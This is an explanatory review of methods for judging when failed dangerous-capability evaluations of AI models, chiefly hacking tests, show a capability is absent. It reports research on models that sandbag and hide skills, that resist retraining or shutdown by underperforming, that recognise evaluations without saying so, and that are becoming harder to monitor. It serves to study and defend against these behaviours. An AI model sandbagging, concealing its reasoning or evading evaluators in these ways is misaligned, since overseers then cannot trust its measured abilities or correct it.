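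Hacking fits that description. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token limit. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the company Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could take it across a safety threshold.

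Attackers don't need to be rich to use such budgets. With a limit of 50 million tokens, an average run cost AISI about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. The invented gang could make 100 attempts for about $1,000. The sampling bound can also be converted to cost per success, the measure Irregular prefers. At $10 an attempt, a success rate of 0.99% means about one break-in per $1,000. So 300 failures at that token limit can't rule out an average cost of about $1,000 per break-in, which a ransom would easily cover.

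A fixed token budget also skews results against long tasks, because it cuts them off first. AISI combined 78 of its hacking tasks with 211 software tasks from METR and found the fewest tokens that any agent had needed for each. Tasks that take a person a minute needed thousands of tokens, and hour-long tasks needed millions. AISI also measured models' time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million lifted the best models' horizon on AISI's narrow hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure appears to be an extrapolation, since AISI elsewhere gives 12 hours as the longest task in the suite.

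In METR's 2024 experiment, GPT-4's performance levelled off by 500,000 tokens, but recent models continue to improve on hacking tasks at a hundred times that budget. AISI notes that METR's results suggest this pattern doesn't hold for all software tasks.

Testers also lower the score when they allow only one answer or withhold feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 9.3 points without feedback and 25.2 when the model was told whether each answer was correct. McFadyen and colleagues consider such feedback most realistic where an outside check exists, as when code runs or fails. Criminals usually have such a check, since they can see whether an exploit opened the server. Using it may expose them, though, because failed attempts on a live network can alert its defenders.

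### Fine-tuning as an attacker would

A developer that releases a model's weights has to assume that attackers will fine-tune it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before attackers could. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good training data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Using OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning methods, they trained the model to stop refusing requests and then to do as well as possible in biology and hacking.

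After fine-tuning, the refusal rate fell to nearly zero and biology scores rose substantially. On one set of long written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the expert baseline of about 20%. Taking the zero as inability would therefore have badly underestimated the model. But the model remained worse than the experts at debugging laboratory protocols, even after extra training aimed at that weakness.

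Hacking scores barely improved. The team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and tested it on harder, professional ones, where its gain was within the margin of error. Other methods, including imitating a stronger model's successes and choosing the best of several proposed actions, added no more than four percentage points. Every model scored 0% without hints on five simulated networks that required a chain of steps. The original model never refused the hacking tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. Web browsing, which helped in biology, gave the hacking model useful information only 4% of the time.

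Retrying was more promising. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the results and estimated that 367 attempts per challenge would raise the success rate on the professional set to 75%. They thought an attacker could feasibly make that many attempts when privately searching public code for flaws, but that needing so many would likely deter anyone who had to stay undetected on a live system.

The 0% in the simulated networks is better evidence than an ordinary null result, because a well-equipped team had tried hard to raise it. Yet many of the failures came from poor time management, trouble with tools and giving up too soon, which a better scaffold might fix. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffolds were simple and that their training data included no real, previously unknown vulnerabilities. They also say further training on the biology documents OpenAI had filtered out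 might add more than their method did.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach the "High" level of danger in either field. The group based this conclusion partly on a comparison with OpenAI's o3, which the company had already placed below "High" and which beat the fine-tuned model on most tests. If the testers failed to draw out a modest amount of capability, that would therefore matter less than it would for a model just under the threshold.

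### Old models and missing settings in academic papers

Researchers outside safety teams also report what AI can't do. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields. It compared the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of the evaluation, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined scale of ability. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The lag behind the best available model was growing by about four points a year.

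Most papers don't give their test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate them. In the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the scale, the median gap was only 3.52 points. This gap is in the same direction as the larger figure, but its smaller size is a reason for some caution about that figure.

Among full-text papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, which lets them work through a problem before answering, only 21.2% disclosed whether it was on. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts nonetheless drew conclusions about AI in general. A developer who cites such a paper to show that models can't do something may be relying on results from an old model tested with its reasoning mode off.

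Gringras and Salahshoor call the mismatch a "publication elicitation gap". Their index measures how old or cheap the tested model was, not how much more a skilled user could have got from it. They didn't rerun any of the evaluations, and they point out that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". Some of the reported failures would probably persist with a better model and better settings, but the audit can't show how many.

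### Running an elicitation experiment

AISI wrote a checklist to make its own experiments comparable. Researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, run a small pilot, and keep tuning tasks separate from the tasks they report. They fix obvious failures, check that the model has suitable tools, and try the prompting techniques that might help. They also record the attempts that didn't help, so later readers can see how hard they tried. AISI uses these experiments to represent attackers with different levels of elicitation skill, knowledge of the field, and access to computing power.

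*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on AISI's protocol. It suggests that evaluators explore by hand with two to five tasks, tune their prompts and settings on 70–80% of the rest, and keep the other 20–30% for the final test. The guidance calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of tasks matters more. It also recommends that evaluators document the model's reasoning effort, any safeguards they left on and each change they made to the prompts.

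This division weakens a null result. If the 300 hypothetical attempts were all separate tasks, the final test would contain between 60 and 90 of them, and the bound would rise from 0.99% to 4.9% with 60 tasks or 3.3% with 90. But testers hold tasks back to avoid an inflated score, which is hardly a danger when the score is zero. If the final prompts and tools fail even on the tasks used to tune them, it seems reasonable to count those failures as well.

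A more serious problem for tuning is that testers can't tell which prompt is best when every prompt scores zero. They need easier tasks of the same kind, or a measure of partial progress. For example, AISI's simulated network The Last Ones has 32 separately scored steps, so testers can see that a change takes the model from step 5 to step 12 long before the model completes an attack.

### Putting a measured gap into the bound

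Suppose such experiments suggest that the criminals' odds of success are three times the testers'. The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, p / (1 − p). If the testers' bound is p and the ratio between the two sets of odds is g, the bound for the attacker is:

attacker's bound = g × p / (1 − p + g × p)

With p = 0.99% and g = 3, the attacker's bound is about 2.9%. Multiplying the odds instead of the success rate keeps the result below 100%, whereas tripling a success rate of 40% would give 120%. At rates as low as 0.99%, the two methods give nearly the same answer. To bring the attacker's bound below 1%, the testers would need 892 attempts without a success instead of 299.

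Published measurements give a sense of how much the answer depends on g:

| Measured change | Ratio of odds | 0.99% becomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 with METR's better scaffold, 30% to 38% | 1.4 | 1.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, one long run replaced by ten shorter ones at the same total cost, 42% to 61% | 2.2 | 2.1% |
| GPT-4 before and after OpenAI's own training, 5% to 30% | 8.1 | 7.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo on memory errors with the Naptime scaffold, 5% to 71% | 47 | 32% |

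The ratio is uncertain too. METR's figures of 30% and 38% each have a margin of about six points. If the true figures were 24% and 44%, at the far ends of those margins, the ratio would be 2.5 and the bound would be 2.4%. An evaluator who wants a cautious bound should use a high estimate of the ratio, not the most likely one.

Each row also compares two setups that someone tried. The attacker may have a third setup that is better than both, so even an exact measurement can understate the gap.

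### When the testers start from zero

The adjustment assumes that better elicitation multiplies the odds of success by a similar amount on every task. It fails when a task is impossible with the testers' setup but possible with the attacker's, since no multiple of zero gives a positive rate. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester with a limit of 10 million could have run 3,000 attempts, all of them failures, and reported an upper bound of 0.1% on the success rate. Tripling the odds would have raised that bound to 0.3%, but neither bound would have applied to the model's success rate with 30 million tokens.

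A more cautious method treats tasks the model might solve with better elicitation like an untested family of attacks. If such tasks make up 8% of the criminals' attacks, and the model might succeed at all of them, the bound is 8% plus 92% of 2.9%, or 10.7%. AISI's late solves also made up 8% of its tasks, but that figure can't be assumed to apply to the invented model, which has solved no tasks, because it comes from models that had already solved many of the others.

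The gap between measured and achievable capability generally transfers poorly from one domain or model to another. The same fine-tuning effort brought large gains in biology and almost none in hacking. In the experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, the gain on FrontierMath averaged 11.7 points, with a spread of 11 points across only 12 tasks. Newer models usually gain more from a long run than older ones did, so a gap measured on last year's model may understate the gap for a current one. Ten shorter parallel runs, however, helped newer models less than older ones, and three newer models did worse on FrontierMath with these than with one long run.

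The most useful measurement therefore comes from running the same model on easier tasks in the same family, with the attacker's budget. If success is still rising at the highest budget, the testers haven't found the limit, and if it has levelled off, the limit may be the model's or only that of their scaffold. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests on The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off because it seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the steps. Testers also need the easier tasks because success that stays near zero on a hard task could be due to either a weak model or a bad setup.

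### Whether a strong test team is enough

Redwood Research would settle much of this by comparing the testers' labour and skill with the criminals'. In its hypothetical example, 100 contractors put in 500 person-days in a week, while five criminals put in about 325 in three months. A team of five testers would put in only 25 in a week. Newly published methods give the criminals no lasting advantage, because the testers can read the same papers.

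This is persuasive for a lone attacker or a small gang, but the comparison needs to include computing power as well as people. A hundred experts limited to 2 million tokens could miss a break-in that an amateur gets by letting the model run for longer. Calendar time may matter too, because five people who return to a problem for three months can try ideas that nobody would have had in the first week.

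The objection is that a released model faces far more than one gang. Millions of users may try it, and the criminals need only copy the best method that any of them publishes. No red team can match all of them. Redwood Research's remedy is to rerun the tests as methods advance. This works only if the testers do so before criminals adopt the new methods, and if they can restrict the model when it shows the dangerous capability.

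A company that serves the model from its own computers can rerun the tests and withdraw the model if necessary. A strong team's failure to find a dangerous capability is then good evidence that specific attackers couldn't draw it out with current methods, provided the team's budget was at least as large as theirs. Once the weights are public, the developer can still rerun the tests but can't withdraw the model. OpenAI's seven-figure effort to fine-tune gpt-oss was strong evidence about what attackers with similar means could do in August 2025, but it is much weaker evidence about what someone could do by downloading the same weights later and using a better scaffold.

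## How often an evaluation finds a capability that is there

Testers can check an evaluation by running it on a model that they already know has the capability. Suppose a new model tries to break into servers and fails 300 times. If a model that can break into servers also fails 300 times in the same evaluation, the new model's failures are almost no evidence that it lacks the skill. Those failures are much more reassuring if the testers find the skill in the capable model every time.

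### Detection rates and false alarms

The detection rate is the probability that an evaluation finds a capability when the model has it. The false-alarm rate is the probability that the evaluation reports the capability in a model that lacks it, perhaps because the model came across a leaked solution to an exercise. Kaur calls these rates q₁ and q₀. If testers run the evaluation n times and find nothing, they should multiply the odds that the model has the capability by:

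Λ = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n

A null result multiplies the odds that a model has the capability by the chance that the evaluation misses a capable model, divided by the chance that it correctly finds nothing in an incapable one. With a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, one null result divides the odds by nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful answer to provide as much evidence that a model's harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

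A high detection rate is worth little if the false-alarm rate is nearly as high:

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | One null result multiplies the odds by | Five null results multiply them by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 0.00002 |
| 90% | 85% | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the evaluation reports the capability nine times out of ten whether or not it is there, so a null result is equally unlikely in both cases. Red teams usually publish an attack success rate, which corresponds only to q₁, and that isn't enough to judge how strong the evidence from a null result is.

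In the formula, n is the number of whole testing campaigns, for the same reason that an adaptive red-teamer's hundred prompts count as one trial. Kaur counts a second trial only when someone restarts the procedure with a different operator or random seed and carries nothing over.

By this standard, the invented testers have n = 1, because they used one team and one set of tools for all 300 attempts. The sampling bound assumes that only bad luck could make them miss a capability. On that assumption, if the model had a 1% chance of success on each attempt, they would detect the capability with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. But a poor scaffold or a hidden skill would lower the chance of success on all 300 attempts, and the testers can't tell from the 300 failures whether this has happened.

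### Positive controls

To estimate the detection rate, testers need a positive control, a model they know has the capability. Kaur says that AI developers routinely build such models but that almost none report how often their procedure finds the capability in them.

Suppose the invented testers run their campaign on ten control models and find the capability in seven. The estimated detection rate is 70%, but the 95% lower limit is only about 39%. Even ten out of ten would give a lower limit of 74%, and the testers would need 29 controls without a miss to show that the rate is at least 90%. Few developers have 29 suitable models. They could run several campaigns on each of a few models, but results from the same model would be correlated, like repeated attempts at one task.

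The controls also have to be about as hard to detect as the target. A campaign of 30 attempts has a 96% chance of detecting a control that succeeds 10% of the time, but only a 26% chance of detecting a model that succeeds 1% of the time. If 1% is the level that matters, a much stronger control will make the campaign look far more sensitive than it is. The most informative control is barely above the dangerous level, and testers are least likely to have that kind.

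To estimate the false-alarm rate, testers need models that lack the capability. Kaur considers this harder because they have to be sure the capability is absent. If they can only put an upper limit on the rate, using that limit is the cautious choice. In hacking exercises, they can check whether each success came from an exploit or the model came across the answer some other way, so the rate should be close to zero.

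### How much doubt a null result leaves

Suppose the testers start with a 30% probability that the new model has the capability, and their evaluation never gives a false alarm. Of 1,000 such models, 300 would have the capability and 700 would not. An evaluation with a 90% detection rate would miss the capability in 30 of the 300 and would also find nothing in the 700. After a null result, the chance that the model has the capability is therefore 30 out of 730, or 4.1%. With a 50% detection rate, the chance is 150 out of 850, or 17.6%.

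The testers may also suspect that their design could never find the capability, perhaps because every exercise requires a tool that the model can't operate. If they give this a 20% chance and otherwise expect 90% detection, then out of 1,000 models, 300 of which have the capability, the design would miss an average of 60 capable models because of this flaw and another 24 by chance. It would also find nothing in the 700 models that lack the capability. So if the evaluation finds nothing, the chance that the model has the capability is 84 out of 784, or 10.7%.

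Repeating the campaign can catch the 24 but never the 60. However many times the testers repeat it, the figure stays above 60 out of 760, or 7.9%:

| Null campaigns in a row | 90% detection | 50% detection | 90% detection, with a 20% chance that the design is blind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.1% | 17.6% | 10.7% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 9.7% | 8.2% |
| 3 | 0.04% | 5.1% | 7.9% |
| 5 | 0.0004% | 1.3% | 7.9% |

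After three campaigns that find nothing, a mediocre evaluation with some chance of finding the capability on each repeat leaves less doubt than an excellent one whose design might be blind to it. The null results also raise the probability that the design is blind from 20% to about 26%, because a blind design always produces null results and a working one sometimes finds the capability.

Uncertainty about the detection rate has a similar but milder effect, because every repeat shares the same unknown rate. If the testers start from a uniform prior on the rate and know only that they caught seven of ten controls, five campaigns that find nothing leave a 0.5% chance that the model has the capability. The chance would be a third as large if they knew the rate was exactly 67%, which is the average of their estimate after the controls.

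When the same doubt applies to every test, evaluators therefore need a different kind of test. If a second design has its own separate 20% chance of being unable to detect the capability, one null result from each design leaves a 3.3% chance that the model has it, which is lower than any number of repeats of the first design could reach. But two designs that look different may fail for the same reason. If there is a 10% chance that something makes both unable to detect the capability, the chance that the model has it can't fall below 4.1%, however often both are run.

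Kaur applies similar reasoning to a model that settles on one strategy as soon as it infers that it is being tested. Every result then depends on that strategy, so no combination of tests can reveal more about the model than the strategy allows.

### Experiments with hidden capabilities

Researchers can create positive controls by hiding a skill in a model and checking whether testers can recover it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) used small models that performed well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise did no better than a much weaker model. The password showed what each model could do, so the researchers could measure how much of the skill each elicitation method recovered without it.

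Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden skill at coding or mathematics, although multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Demonstrations from a weak model recovered only part of the hidden skill. Reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, recovered most of the coding skill. It did much worse in mathematics because the locked model so rarely gave a good answer that there was little to reward.

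A later comparison, *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025), tested prompting with examples, training against refusals, and fine-tuning, all on password-locked models. It found fine-tuning generally the most effective, according to the summary in *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026).

In these experiments the researchers knew there was something to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind test run by researchers from AISI, the nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests, and the other three were honest, though some had odd habits that might arouse suspicion. A second team, not knowing which models were honest, had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activations.

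The second team classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and one of the two sandbaggers. The other sandbagger was Cedar, and the team wrote that it was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". After another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

In the first result, the team caught one of two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three of the others, so at face value a clean verdict from this team was evidence of sandbagging. These rates are not reliable estimates, because the 95% lower limit for one success in two is 2.5%, and Taylor and colleagues think the rules of the game led the team to exaggerate its suspicions. In a practice round with simpler models, testers caught one of two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms. The comparison suggests that whether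 people catch a sandbagging model depends a great deal on how well it hides its skill.

Recovering the skill was much easier than recognising that a model was hiding it. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration from the same test restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, though the researchers tried this on one of them only after the game. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, in one case by 10 percentage points, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. This hardly matters for a claim that a capability is absent, because testers can't make that claim if the score rises to a dangerous level, whatever the reason for the rise.

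Jang and colleagues tested whether models could resist reinforcement learning, which developers use when nobody can supply good demonstrations. They trained 14-billion-parameter models to underperform and then tried to undo this. On one coding benchmark, a model that normally passed about 65% of test cases passed about 20% when underperforming. Reinforcement learning raised the score of a version weakly trained to underperform to two or three times its starting level, but barely changed the score of a strongly trained one. Fine-tuning on correct solutions from a smaller model then brought both back to normal within about 100 training steps.

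| Method | Password-locked models (2024) | Blind test (2025) | Models trained to resist (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | Not tested | Unreliable, with many false alarms | Not tested |
| Reinforcement learning | Most of the skill in coding, much less in mathematics | Not tested | Little or nothing from the most resistant models |
| Fine-tuning on correct demonstrations of the same task | Most of the skill, often from one demonstration | All of it, from one demonstration | All of it, within 10 to 100 steps |
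| Fine-tuning on other tasks | Worked between hidden subjects, poorly from subjects outside them | Worked if the model underperformed broadly, not selectively | Not tested |

These results make a single null result from reinforcement learning harder to interpret. When Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on hacking, its scores barely moved. That could mean the model had reached its limit, which is the obvious explanation, or that it was resisting the training. Jang and colleagues found that resistance was harder to sustain on tasks with several separately scored parts than on multiple-choice questions, so scoring each step of an attack also helps with this problem.

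The table also shows why the invented testers would need demonstrations in all four families. One of the blind test's sandbaggers hid only its hacking skill, and training on other subjects would not have revealed that skill. Redwood Research describes the same risk for a developer who trains a model on five dangerous tasks and tests it on five others. The model might underperform on just one of the test tasks, and the training would not correct that behaviour. With one worked example of a break-in for each family, the testers could fine-tune the model and rerun the exercises. That would probably strengthen their claim more than several thousand extra attempts with the original prompts.

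### Whether planted cases resemble natural ones

Researchers made all the models in these experiments underperform. Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons why a capability that became hidden on its own might be harder to recover. Their locked models followed a simple rule, while natural underperformance could depend on context in complicated ways. The models had also just practised the skill, which may have made it easier to recover. And a model that underperforms naturally might never produce the occasional good answer that reinforcement learning needs.

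Other differences could have the opposite effect. The sandbaggers in the blind test had learned to underperform without reasoning about it, so the testers couldn't catch them by reading their reasoning. Taylor and colleagues note that a model that works out its strategy in writing could be easier to catch, or harder if it adapts to the testers' efforts. The models that resisted reinforcement learning did reason openly about underperforming. Another AI model could tell them apart from honest but weaker models, even from their final answers alone.

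Redwood Research gives a theoretical reason to expect the fine-tuning results to carry over. A sandbagging model reasons, in one way or another, that it should do badly on the test. Dropping that reasoning is a simple change, so it should take few examples, as stopping a model from refusing does. If this is right, the exact mechanism matters little, and success on a varied set of planted cases is good evidence. Greenblatt and colleagues provide some support from a toy task. Models that had learned to underperform from the start of their training also recovered, though they needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models that had learned it later.

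Researchers can plant a skill in a model and check whether testers find it, but this only measures how often testers recover skills that somebody has already seen. To plant a skill, researchers need a model that displays it openly under some condition. If a model has an ability that nobody has drawn out in any setting, such as the ability to learn over a month inside a company's network, researchers can't build a control for it, and the detection rate for that ability remains unknown.

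### When the target recognises the test

A positive control also gives the wrong detection rate if the target hides its skill in tests and the control does not. Kaur calls this the sharpest form of the sandbagging problem, because the control results would look excellent. To sandbag this way, the target must recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and then act on that.

How much sandbagging lowers the detection rate depends on how consistently the model holds back. Suppose a model would succeed on 10% of attempts but deliberately fails 80% of the time, deciding afresh on each attempt. Its success rate in the test is 2%, and a campaign of 300 attempts would still catch it more than 99% of the time. With a true rate of 1%, the chance of catching it would fall from 95% to 45%. Inconsistent sandbagging is therefore mostly a problem when the true success rate is near the lowest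 rate the campaign can reliably detect. A model that holds back on every attempt would never succeed in the test, so more attempts with the same design would not reveal the capability.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements of whether models can recognise a test. It showed 12 models a mixture of 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. AUROC, here the probability that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each company scored higher than that company's older models, so current models probably do better still.

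The answers depended on how Li and colleagues asked the question. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, Opus 4.6 chose "test" about 60% of the time with one version of the question and at least 95% of the time with another. They treat their figures as an upper limit on how often models would notice a test without prompting, provided that the models answer honestly. That condition may not hold, because a model willing to hide its hacking skill might also deny recognising a test.

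Testers often look instead for remarks in a model's written reasoning that it may be under evaluation. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite AISI's results for two versions of Claude to show how this can mislead:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
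| Mentioned the test unprompted | 11.0% | 2.3% |

The newer model was much better at identifying tests, but counting only the unprompted remarks would have made it seem less aware of them.

Reading the model's internal activations might avoid this problem. Donnelly and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model to put a particular symbol in its answer when it recognised an evaluation, without discussing the evaluation in its reasoning. They then tried three families of methods for reading activations, and none could reliably predict when the symbol would appear. The model relied mostly on obvious cues. With no special instructions, it marked 91% of questions from the multiple-choice exam MMLU but only 1% of the tasks in AgentHarm, which gives AI agents harmful assignments. The methods failed even in this fairly easy case, although they might do better on a model that was not trained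 to behave this way.

It is less clear whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence and calls it mixed. Knecht and colleagues found that adding or removing remarks about being tested had little effect on the answers of several open models, while Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. Most of this work concerns whether models behave more safely in tests, not whether they conceal skill.

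*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) addresses the question of skill more directly. Models underperformed more when given prompts designed to heighten their awareness of evaluation. Coding was largely an exception, since models said they would do badly and then wrote correct code. This is mildly reassuring for hacking tests, which depend heavily on working code. However, the models that Jang and colleagues trained managed to write code that ran but failed its tests, so the difficulty of underperforming on coding isn't permanent.

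### Whether testers may assume that sandbagging is unlikely

A developer who can't rule out sandbagging by training might argue instead that it is unlikely. Redwood Research's essay gives three kinds of evidence for this, but each has weakened or has a serious exception.

The first kind of evidence against sandbagging is that the model can't work out how to do it. According to the essay, the models of its day could barely reason this way, and probably not reliably. This evidence is no longer available for leading models. Jang and colleagues gave several of them a motive to underperform on biology tests by saying that high scores would lead to retraining or shutdown. With full information and encouragement, accuracy fell by about 58 percentage points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the prompt said only that they were in training, most models answered honestly or withheld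 dangerous information for safety reasons.

In a second experiment, 12 models could learn about their training by reading files. Jang and colleagues' automated judge classified 17.9% of trials as deliberate resistance to training when the files contained the least information, and 23.3% when they contained the most. Many other models reasoned about the situation without acting on it. The argument that sandbagging is unlikely now depends on models' inclinations, which are harder for testers to measure than skills and could change with another round of training.

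The second kind of evidence is a smooth trend. If each new model has been somewhat better at hacking than the last, a model that shows no improvement will stand out, and a model failing on purpose would have trouble failing at the right rate to match the trend. This works only for skills that improve predictably. Many don't, and a new dangerous capability may have no earlier results to compare with.

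The third kind is an unsuspicious pattern of strengths and weaknesses. Models usually do better on easy problems than on hard ones, so a model that failed easy hacking tasks while excelling at ordinary programming would look odd. Redwood Research argues that if a model sandbags on only a few tasks, people may notice the gap. If it sandbags on many, its developers will keep training it to do better and may remove the behaviour by accident.

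The blind test is evidence against relying on appearances alone. Cedar underperformed broadly and looked exactly like a weaker model, so the testers cleared it. They also suspected an honest model that really was weak. A developer is better placed than those testers because it knows how much computing power went into the model and would expect more from it. A model would therefore probably struggle to hide general abilities such as programming from its developer, but it could much more easily hide a narrow skill whose normal level nobody knows.

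Monitoring the model's reasoning could provide a fourth kind of evidence, but it may be getting less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports from pre-release testing that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. METR (2026) saw substantial reasoning about the evaluation when it examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It said it could become more concerned if future models showed far less undesirable behaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had avoided training against the model's written reasoning. Avoiding this reduces the pressure on a model to conceal its intentions. Without that precaution, a lack of suspicious reasoning would be much weaker evidence that the model wasn't sandbagging.

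## Combining the doubts into one stated confidence

The hypothetical testers have a bound of 0.99% and several reasons to distrust it. Whoever decides whether to release the model needs one statement that accounts for all of these reasons, and the testers can't produce it by widening the bound for each one.

Widening the bound works when the doubt is about the size of a number. Suppose the testers have now made 60 failed attempts on industrial systems. They estimate that attacks on such systems make up a fifth of real attacks, and that criminals' chance of success is three times their own. The bound is then 2.9%.

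A doubt about whether an assumption holds at all can't be handled by adjusting the bound. For example, if the model recognised the exercises and failed on purpose, its failures are not evidence about its skill, so no factor will correct the bound. The testers can only judge how likely this is and lower their confidence in the bound accordingly.

Doubt about elicitation can either lower the testers' confidence or raise the bound they state. A general fear that the scaffold was poor lowers confidence. Once the testers have measured the elicitation gap on easier tasks, they can build it into the bound, and the remaining doubt is whether the true gap is larger than the one they used. They can reduce that doubt by assuming a larger gap, but this raises the bound. If the criminals' odds are ten times the testers' own, the bound is about 9%.

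*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) makes a similar distinction for safety software. Engineers can easily calculate how much confidence further tests would add, but working out how much to subtract for doubts about the assumptions behind the tests is harder and usually takes expert judgement.

### From a bound and a doubt to a single number

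The experts who assessed the protection software at the Sizewell B reactor couldn't agree that it would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so the regulators settled for a claim of less than once in 1,000. Bishop and colleagues recall that, at one stage, people seemed to treat the weaker claim as certain because they were fairly confident of the stronger one. In their paper, Bishop and colleagues work out when this reasoning is legitimate.

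Suppose an assessor believes that a failure rate is below y, with doubt x, and will say nothing more. The most pessimistic belief that fits this statement puts the rate at exactly y with probability 1 − x, and makes failure certain with probability x. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most:

(1 − x) × y + x = x + y − xy

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the "failure" is a successful dangerous attempt, and the formula limits the chance that the criminals' next attempt succeeds.

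The formula requires a probability that the bound is wrong, so the testers have to make an extra assumption. They have to treat the 95% in their sampling bound as a degree of belief, which means assigning a 5% probability to a success rate above the bound.

With a doubt of 5% and a bound of 1%, the limit is 5.95%. If the testers also see a 10% chance that their exercises don't represent real attacks, the total doubt is at most 15% and the limit rises to 15.85%. Ten times as many failed attempts would cut the bound to 0.1%, but the limit would fall only to about 15.1%.

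The doubt and the bound enter the formula in the same way, so the larger one mostly determines the result. To treat a rate of one in 1,000 as certain, an expert would need 99.91% confidence that the true rate is below one in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues call the result too conservative for practical use when it rests on prior beliefs alone.

The testers can make this limit less pessimistic. For the 5% doubt about luck, the formula uses the worst case, a model that succeeds every time, but such a model could not have failed 300 representative tests. Under a uniform prior, the average success rate after 300 failures is about 0.33%. If the testers keep the worst case for the 10% doubt about representativeness and use this average for the remaining 90%, the limit is 10.3%. It cannot fall below 10%, because failures on unrepresentative exercises are not evidence against a high success rate in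 real attacks.

Bishop and colleagues show how quickly representative tests can reduce the effect of an expert's doubt. An expert who is 95% confident that a system fails less than 0.05% of the time can conclude only that the chance of failure on the next use is at most 5.05%. This limit falls to 0.23% after ten tests without a failure and to 0.069% after 100. It never falls below the original 0.05% unless the expert also assigns some probability to the system having no faults at all. If that probability is one half, the limit after 1,000 tests without a failure is about 0.019%. An evaluator could apply the same reasoning by assigning some probability to the model being unable to do the task.

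The formula covers one attempt, and Bishop and colleagues warn against using its answer to calculate the risk over many. If the criminals make 100 attempts and the testers treat 15.85% as an independent chance on each, they will wrongly conclude that at least one success is almost certain. The 15% doubt is about a single fact that is the same for every attempt. The correct limit is therefore 69%, which is 15% plus 85% of the 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at a rate of 1%. Ten times as many failed tests would lower that limit to 23%, though they would hardly change the limit for a single attempt.

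### Reasoning from partial beliefs

Conservative Bayesian inference extends this approach to assessors who have test results and only a few firm beliefs. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible success rate. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that few assessors can defend a complete prior, so assessors often choose a convenient curve. That curve contains assumptions they didn't intend, and a clean run of tests does little to correct them.

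In the conservative method, the assessor states only beliefs they can justify, such as being 80% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement. In effect, the assessor updates all of them on the test results and reports the least reassuring answer. The formula x + y − xy is the special case with no test results. According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), the answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one as the assessor specifies more of the prior.

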